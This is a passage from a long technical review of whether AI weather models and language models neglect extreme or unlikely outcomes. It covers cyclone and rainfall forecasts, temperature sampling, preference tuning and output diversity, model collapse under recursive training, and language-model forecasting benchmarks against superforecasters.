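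Fuxi's forecasts for Dubai point to blurring in particular. Its five-day forecast peaked at about 25 mm, below the old local record, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. Storms this wet were equally rare in the training data for both forecasts, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute most of it to the loss of small-scale detail over longer forecasts. They trace this loss partly to the double penalty and partly to neural networks' tendency to learn large features more readily than small ones.

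### Generative models on extremes

Models that predict probabilities offer a more direct test of whether the loss is the main problem. Their training doesn't push them towards a single mean, so they should do much better on extremes if it is. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar difficulty with records, since they learn from the same ERA5 data, but did not test any. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues did, and found that WeatherNext2 predicted the heat records of 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This is evidence against the idea that every model trained on past weather must fail beyond it, at least for heat a few days ahead.

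Messori and colleagues found promising results for generative models too, but warn that many come from the models' own developers and that none systematically tests forecasts of record-breaking events. In one case, a generative ensemble called GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble during an exceptional heatwave in northern China in June 2023. The averages of both ensembles still underestimated the heat in the northeast.

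The review left out preprints, one of which gives the most detailed comparison for cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones: GenCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext2). For each storm, it compared about 50 forecasts per model, up to 15 days ahead, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

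The AI models predicted where the storms would go better than the physics-based ensemble did. FGN gave the actual location a higher probability than the ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and an operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. Both models also had a larger advantage in CRPS around cyclones than over the whole globe, which is the opposite of what critics of average loss would expect.

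GenCast and FGN produce ensembles rather than a single mean forecast, but their peak winds were still too weak. Those of the physics-based ensemble were closer to the reference. GenCast and FGN had similar wind biases at short and medium lead times, even though GenCast learns by removing noise and FGN by minimising the CRPS.

The models may have learned to forecast weak cyclones from ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in these storms. The developers of both models had fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational estimates, in which cyclones are stronger, but the forecast wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5. If ERA5 is the cause, the problem is errors in the data rather than their limited range, and a longer record with the same errors would not fix it. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove this. They also did not select the storms for breaking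 records, so their results provide little evidence about extrapolation.

Although the forecast winds were weak, their relationship with pressure was realistic. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.88 in the operational estimates, −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast. FGN's loss scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward getting this relationship right.

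Probabilities help less when developers add them after training than when they train the model to predict them. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tests GraphCast, Fuxi and a third point-forecast model on extremes worldwide and on two events from 2022, the floods in Pakistan and a heatwave in China. Running each model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions brought its forecasts closer to those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS, an AI model trained to predict probabilities, but did not match either. The choice of AI model mattered more than the method of varying the starting conditions, and all the ensembles predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. The advantage of AIFS ENS fits the view that the training loss matters, but AIFS ENS also differs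 from the other models in design.

Training data can also cause faults that seem to come from the loss function. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. AI weather models lack this "butterfly effect", whether they issue point forecasts or generate ensembles. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design and squared-error loss on different selections of data. The butterfly effect appeared in networks trained on the full data but not in those trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. The main cause was therefore training data that left out small, fast processes. The more realistic networks were also about seven times less accurate at predicting the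 slow variables, so a model that behaves more like the atmosphere doesn't necessarily forecast it better.

Repeating the cyclone experiment with a generative model would help to separate the two explanations for poor forecasts of extremes. If a generative model also failed on cyclones stronger than any in its training data, a better loss function alone would not be enough. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that extends the method to rain. One AI model learns from a detailed physics-based simulation of Western Europe, and another learns from the same simulation with the heaviest rain masked. Because the full simulation contains the masked extremes, the researchers can check whether the second model reproduces them.

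## Do language models favour typical answers?

Language models often favour typical answers. Unlikely answers can disappear when a program turns a model's word probabilities into text, when developers tune the model to people's preferences, or when they train new models on text written by older ones. The first stage of training, called pretraining, is not the main reason, because developers train the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text using the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities for common and rare words alike.

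Suppose that after "She ordered a cup of", the next word is "coffee" in 60% of texts, "tea" in 30% and "cocoa" in 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected logarithmic score of 0.90, where lower is better. A model that gives 78%, 20% and 2% scores 1.02. Pretraining minimises this score, so it favours keeping cocoa at 10%, although a model can still misjudge phrases that are too rare in the training data.

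### Choosing the next word

Turning a model's probabilities into text is called decoding. The simplest method is to draw each word at random according to its probability, so that one order in ten is for cocoa. Another is to choose the likeliest word every time, so that every order is for coffee. Many systems use something in between, by raising each probability to a power $\gamma$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%:

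$$p_\gamma(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\gamma}}$$

Any power above 1 sharpens the distribution, making likely words more probable and unlikely ones less probable. Developers usually set the "temperature", which is $1/\gamma$. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which in the example gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-p sampling instead keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and discards the rest.

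| Decoding method | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the model's own probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Top-p at 90% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Always choose the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing some unlikely words makes sense because even rare bad choices add up over a long answer. If each word has a 1% chance of being a bad choice, a 200-word answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a 2026 paper on how predictable model writing is, cites earlier work showing that human writing does not sit at the most probable end of a model's distribution. The paper adds that text chosen for being improbable is often defective.

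Choosing likely words doesn't guarantee a likely answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature word by word differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. A has one possible ending, and B has three equally likely ones. The most likely whole answer then begins with A, at 40%, while each of the others has a 20% chance. A program that always chooses the most likely next word will start with B and miss the most likely answer. Sampling each word at a temperature of 0.5 reduces that answer's chance from 40% to 31%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them to total 100% raises it to 57%.

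### When there is one right answer

Sharpening usually helps when a question has one right answer. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that over many such questions each answer is right as often as its probability implies. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46\%$ of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 before sampling raises this to 53%, and always choosing the most likely answer raises it to 60%. No method can do better without more information, because the most likely answer is the best forecast under a loss function that counts answers only as right or wrong.

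The benefit depends on whether right answers are more probable than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures this with the gap $\delta$, the average log probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones. If $P$ is the accuracy at a given power $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the gap among answers drawn at that power, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\gamma} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

Sharpening raises accuracy while $\delta$ is positive and lowers it while $\delta$ is negative. If a model gives a common misconception a probability of 60% and the truth 30%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one reduces the chance of a correct answer from 30% to about 20%, and always choosing the most likely answer reduces it to zero.

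On mathematics and programming, the gap often seems to be positive. Karan and Du sharpened the probabilities of whole answers from three small models without further training. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this nearly matched reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can verify, and on a programming test it did better. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that on 250 of the MATH500 problems, a sharpening method that used sixteen candidate answers raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. Training the model to imitate the sharpened distribution raised accuracy by 11.6 points with a single answer per problem.

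The exact power may not matter much. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling methods don't reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Generating several answers and keeping the best-graded one reproduced most of the gains. When they trained a model to match the intended distribution much more closely, the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that the methods work by finding answers that were already likely under the original model.

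Sharpening does more harm when a user can check many attempts and needs only one to be right. If the right answer has a probability of 10%, it has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts. After squaring, that chance falls to 36%. Karan and Du cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models on the first attempt but worse over many attempts. Their own method avoided this loss of variety, so a model can give better first answers without doing worse over many attempts.

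### Raters who prefer familiar text

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then tune it to human preferences by having people compare or rate answers and adjusting the model to produce answers people would rate highly, while penalising it for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text and that tuning turns this preference into sharpening. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as truer. The researchers describe the reward for an answer $y$ as

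$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $p(y)$ is its probability under the original model, and $\alpha$ measures how much raters favour typical text. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best the tuned model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward gives

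$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so tuning only sharpens the distribution. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% go to 78%, 20% and 2%. A bias too slight to notice in any one rating can therefore remove most of the rare jokes. But tuning can also promote an unlikely answer if it is good enough. With this squaring, a 10% joke becomes more likely than a 60% one if its true reward is higher by more than about $3.6\beta$.

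To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when the researchers measured probability with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. These values can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they refer to the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in real quality. For instance, a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

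The researchers also measured how varied a model's poems were at each stage of training. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between poems, using numerical representations of the poems' meaning. The original Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining variety, but the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, so raters' preference for familiar text can't explain the whole loss. Some of that earlier drop may be desirable, since a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions can produce varied poems because some of them are off topic.

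Other studies disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning destroyed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It also reports that preference tuning still narrows a model's output when there is more preference data, so collecting more ratings of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem.

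Whether the narrowing is harmful depends on the question. In the work on preference tuning cited by *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the tuned models' answers all had essentially the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For a factual question, that may be what a user wants, provided the answer is right. Such sameness is less welcome in fiction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," and showed three in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold.

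### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers say this works because the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set, while a request for one joke typically gets the most typical joke. With this method, the stories beginning "Without a goodbye," included one about an email from an old friend and another about the last star going out.

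Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for a single answer. People also judged the results to be more varied, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Several answers at once | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
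| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the improvement came from asking for several at once, and the probabilities added little. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Greater variety can also make model output more useful as training data. The researchers had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, then used the questions to train three smaller models. Beforehand, the smaller models had an average accuracy of 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested one at a time reduced this average to 30.6%, while training on questions requested in groups with probabilities raised it to 36.1%.

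An independent test of the method in *Verbalized Sampling* was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many valid answers and compared the method's original prompt with a plain request for all of them. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 77.6% with the original prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for probabilities may therefore be unnecessary when a user wants a complete list.

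Both studies suggest that tuned models still contain many of the answers they rarely give. If changing the prompt can bring these answers out, training has not erased them. The models are like a forecaster who calculates a 30% chance of a flood but publishes "no flood". This problem is easier to fix than a failure to learn the rare case.

### The same answer from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who finds one model's answers too alike would get more variety by trying several models. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured the similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

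For 79% of the combinations of model and request, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word, and most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. The main test used top-p sampling at 90%, which removes the least likely words and so could have caused some of the similarity. But under another decoding method, meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request still scored above 0.8.

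Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. The original study compared its results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Since 61.2% is still two to three times as high, part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

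Nobody in this dispute has a good sample of human answers. Of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined from the original study, 90% compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. Without knowing how often people would make it today, we can't tell whether the models make it more often than people do. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. Of the twelve topics they tested, time also had some of the least varied answers.

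Schaeffer and colleagues also found that simple changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made answers more varied. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the extra variety may have been in the wording.

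### Training on the output of other models

As models write more of the text on the internet, developers may train new models on that text. Even models that learned the frequency of every topic exactly would lose rare material this way. Suppose a topic appears in one of every 1,000 documents. A model learns this frequency and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the topic, in which case no later model can learn it. If each new model is trained this way, the chance that the topic has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

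The topic's expected frequency stays at one in 1,000 because the few runs in which it becomes more common balance the many in which it vanishes. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are of little use to a developer, who will see only one run. Under the conditions the paper studies, that run will almost certainly lose its variety eventually.

Sharpening makes the loss much faster. If each model squares the probabilities before writing, an answer that starts at 10% falls to 2% in the first generation and 0.07% in the second, even with unlimited data.

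Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They measured performance on real articles by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to choose between, so lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34. Later models trained without the original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

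Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated. By the ninth generation, one passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits of different colours. The models had therefore accumulated errors as well as lost rare content. Part of the narrowing probably came from beam search, the method the researchers used to generate text, which looks for highly probable sequences.

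Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers normally add new data to old data rather than replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, error rose in every case, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the output was added to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Larger datasets alone did not explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, with equally large datasets made up only of model output.

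They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the $i$th generation adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, and

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

so the error stays bounded however long the process continues.

Rare content can be lost even when the average error stays bounded. In another experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce minor features such as glasses. The squaring example shows how this can happen. If half of each generation's data is original and the other half comes from a model that squares the probabilities, the 10% answer falls to about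 5% and stays there.

Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat "model collapse" is, partly because they use the term for different things. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of them in conflict, and argues that many predictions of disaster depend on unrealistic conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result doesn't contradict a bound on the error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes the outcome to the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes.

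The most relevant measure for rare content is whether a model still produces it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes forecasting the chance that a rare kind of output will fall below a chosen fraction of its original frequency within a set number of generations of recursive training. A developer who tracked this could notice that a rare kind of output was disappearing even while the average error still looked acceptable.

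## Do language models misjudge unlikely events when they forecast?

Language models misjudge some unlikely events, but not simply by ignoring them. When a quantity is growing fast but may suddenly stop growing, more capable models can make larger errors in predicting how high it will go. The best systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on standard yes-or-no questions, but we can learn little from these tests about how well they forecast events with a chance of only a few per cent.

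### From a question to a probability

A typical forecasting question is whether something will happen by a certain date. One example, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), is whether an official report will show American consumer prices at least 4.0% higher than a year earlier. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually turn a language model into a forecaster. The model writes search queries, and a program retrieves news articles from before the date of the question. The model then reasons about the articles and gives a probability. Many systems repeat this with different prompts or models and combine the answers. Once the outcome is known, researchers score the probability, usually with the Brier score.

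The surest test of a model's forecasting uses questions that nobody can answer yet, but the results may take months or years. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, where they ask the model questions with known answers and try to limit it to information from before the question date.

### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. A program generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

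In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The best system, from Cassi AI, combined several models with automated searches and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

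The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human results stay the same. It adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that when many systems enter every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by luck. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' 57 market questions have the same total weight in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

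Tournaments show a similar change. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance. In February, Metaculus (2026) still put its professionals ahead. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests.

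A good average score on these questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who always gives these probabilities has an average Brier score of 0.149, where lower is better. Predicting every rare event perfectly, with no improvement on the other questions, would lower this to 0.125. A forecaster who still gives 5% for every rare event but improves their Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would rank higher, with an average of 0.099.

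### When growth stops

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute tested 29 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then fall. The models came from seven developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests.

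For each quantity, a model gave its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. The researchers joined the five values into a distribution and scored it with the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. They then calculated a rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models forecast better.

Their main test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. AI players played the games, and the researchers paused each one partway through. They gave the language models a report of about 350 lines on the game's history and asked them to forecast quantities such as the later size of a civilisation's treasury, territory or population. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest of seven time horizons and −0.42 at the longest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, however, it was +0.45.

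The reversal appeared for the four quantities that often fell during the games, but not for the number of technologies, which cannot fall, or for the overall score. Only the result for the treasury was statistically significant on its own. All four quantities could grow faster and faster and then suddenly fall, so the researchers could not tell from the games which of these features caused the reversal. To find out, they showed the models 60 days of rising case numbers from simulated epidemics, without saying what the numbers were, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. In the simulation, a public health measure later cut transmission and cases fell. More capable models again did worse. When the numbers rose in a straight line before a sudden drop, more capable models did better, so a drop alone was not enough to cause the reversal.

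| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| 50 simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years ahead from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
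| Measles in American states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Influenza, two American datasets | +0.14 and +0.22, both possibly chance |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had stopped, so those results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are a fairer test because they include both mild and severe seasons, covering 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962. The reversal did not appear in the influenza data, possibly because those outbreaks grew less explosively.

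A separate experiment compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters before and after post-training, which includes instruction and preference tuning. The models continued a list of numbers instead of giving quantiles. Larger size and post-training both worsened forecasts of simulated epidemics 210 days ahead. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never did so on straight-line growth.

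Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Giving them the country and start date of each COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though the more capable models may have learned the pandemic's course from their training data. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about these episodes. In one forecast of Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

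### A tail in the wrong place

The more capable of these models gave wider ranges and raised their 90% quantile as growth continued. They therefore allowed for very large outcomes, but their 90% quantile was too high when the growth later stopped. The accuracy of the models' 10% quantile hardly depended on capability.

The average model's upper estimate still fell below the actual outcome too often. A 90% quantile should lie above 90% of outcomes, but on average it lay above only 61% in the longest Freeciv forecasts and 21% in the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead. More capable models came closer to 90%, but they could still have worse average scores because a few very large overestimates outweigh many small underestimates. Several models, including o4-mini, had average measles errors above 100,000 cases, while some of the best had errors of about 400.

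A yes-or-no score misses such overshoots. Suppose two forecasts of a state's weekly measles cases both give a 90% chance of 200 cases, but one gives a 10% chance of 1,000 and the other a 10% chance of 100,000. The state then has 200 cases. Both forecasts gave a 10% chance of more than 500 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. The CRPS is 8 for the first forecast and 998 for the second.

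Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in the measles data. They calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Sixteen weeks ahead, more capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55, but worse on the CRPS. Their worse CRPS must therefore have come largely from levels that few outcomes reached.

Which score matters depends on the decision. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its capacity might be better off with a more capable model, but a health agency that buys vaccines in proportion to the model's upper estimate could waste a lot of money. The researchers expect language models to overestimate cases in routine measles seasons and to mistime the peaks of real outbreaks. They have more direct evidence for the overestimates, because they scored case numbers at set dates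 and not the timing of peaks.

The measles result is also somewhat fragile. Without the three models from Mistral, the correlation falls to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The Freeciv result is more robust, and it became stronger when the researchers kept only one model from each family. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 may behave differently. The highest quantile was 90%, so the researchers didn't ask the models directly about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

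### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

The evidence on forecasts near certainty is thin and contradictory. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 14 of the 20 predictions (70%) in which it was at least 90% confident. This suggests overconfidence, but with so few predictions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Another model made 104 predictions with at least 90% confidence and was right on 33.7% of them. That figure conflicts with the paper's own summary, which gives error rates of 15% to 32% for models this confident.

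*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the opposite fault. The models it tested gave more cautious forecasts than prediction markets, even for events the markets priced as almost certain. But this comparison covered only events that happened, and for those a higher probability always looks better.

If models are generally too cautious, moving their forecasts closer to 0% or 100% should help. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that this helped, with the largest gains for forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a similar correction slightly worsened the average Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities given to a win, draw or loss in football, but these outcomes are rarely tail events.

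Such a correction can be dangerous for rare events even when it improves the average. The version in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* multiplies the logarithm of the odds by $\sqrt{3}$:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This correction turns 30% into 19%, 10% into 2.2% and 1% into about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,900. If the true chance is 1%, the corrected forecast is nearly 30 times too low. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse, though, so a developer who chose the correction by its average Brier score would hardly notice the error.

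None of these results shows whether language models are well calibrated below 5% or above 95%. The Kalshi study grouped forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide, so forecasts of 91% and 99.9% fell in the same band, although events forecast at 91% should fail to happen 90 times as often.

### Chances that add up to more than 100%

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether language models favour good outcomes over bad ones. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each model separately for the chance of success, $s^+$, and the chance of failure, $s^-$, in per cent. They then calculated

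$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

and called a model optimistic if its average was positive. Of 16 models from eight developers, 14 had positive averages, between 4.2 and 16.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, at −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly.

However, the formula equals $s^+ + s^- - 100$, so it doesn't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 40% scores +10, and so does one that puts success at 40% and failure at 70%. A positive score shows only that the two estimates add up to more than 100%. The researchers also compare the average estimates for success and failure with 50%, which gives some indication of whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, but the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

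After post-training, the scores fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs of Llama models, so post-training doesn't have one fixed effect on probabilities.

*OptimismBench* is only indirect evidence about rare events, because reasonable answers to its scenarios lie between 20% and 80%. If models overstate small probabilities in the same way, someone who asks about ten unlikely disasters one at a time could greatly overestimate the total risk.

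### Is a 20% chance enough to know?

Most tests of language models as forecasters use yes-or-no questions. Taleb argues that these questions leave out what matters most about extreme events. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, he distinguishes decisions that depend only on whether something happens from those that depend on how large it is. He thinks statistics are much more reliable for yes-or-no decisions.

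Suppose two rivers each have a 20% chance of a flood that causes damage above 10, and that smaller floods cause no damage. For any $x$ of at least 10, the chance of damage above $x$ is $0.2 \times (10/x)^3$ on river A and $0.2 \times (10/x)^{1.1}$ on river B.

| | River A | River B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage above 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of damage above 20 | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Chance of damage above 100 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
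| Chance of damage above 1,000 | 0.00002% | 0.13% |
| Expected damage | 3 | 22 |

A forecaster who says 20% for both rivers is perfectly calibrated on the first question, but the expected damage is more than seven times as high on river B as on river A. An insurer that charged the same premium for both would eventually go bankrupt from claims on river B.

Defenders of probability forecasting include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous. They reply that forecasters can answer questions about several thresholds, which together recover the distribution. The mathematics supports them, because for damage $X$, which can't be negative,

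$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$$

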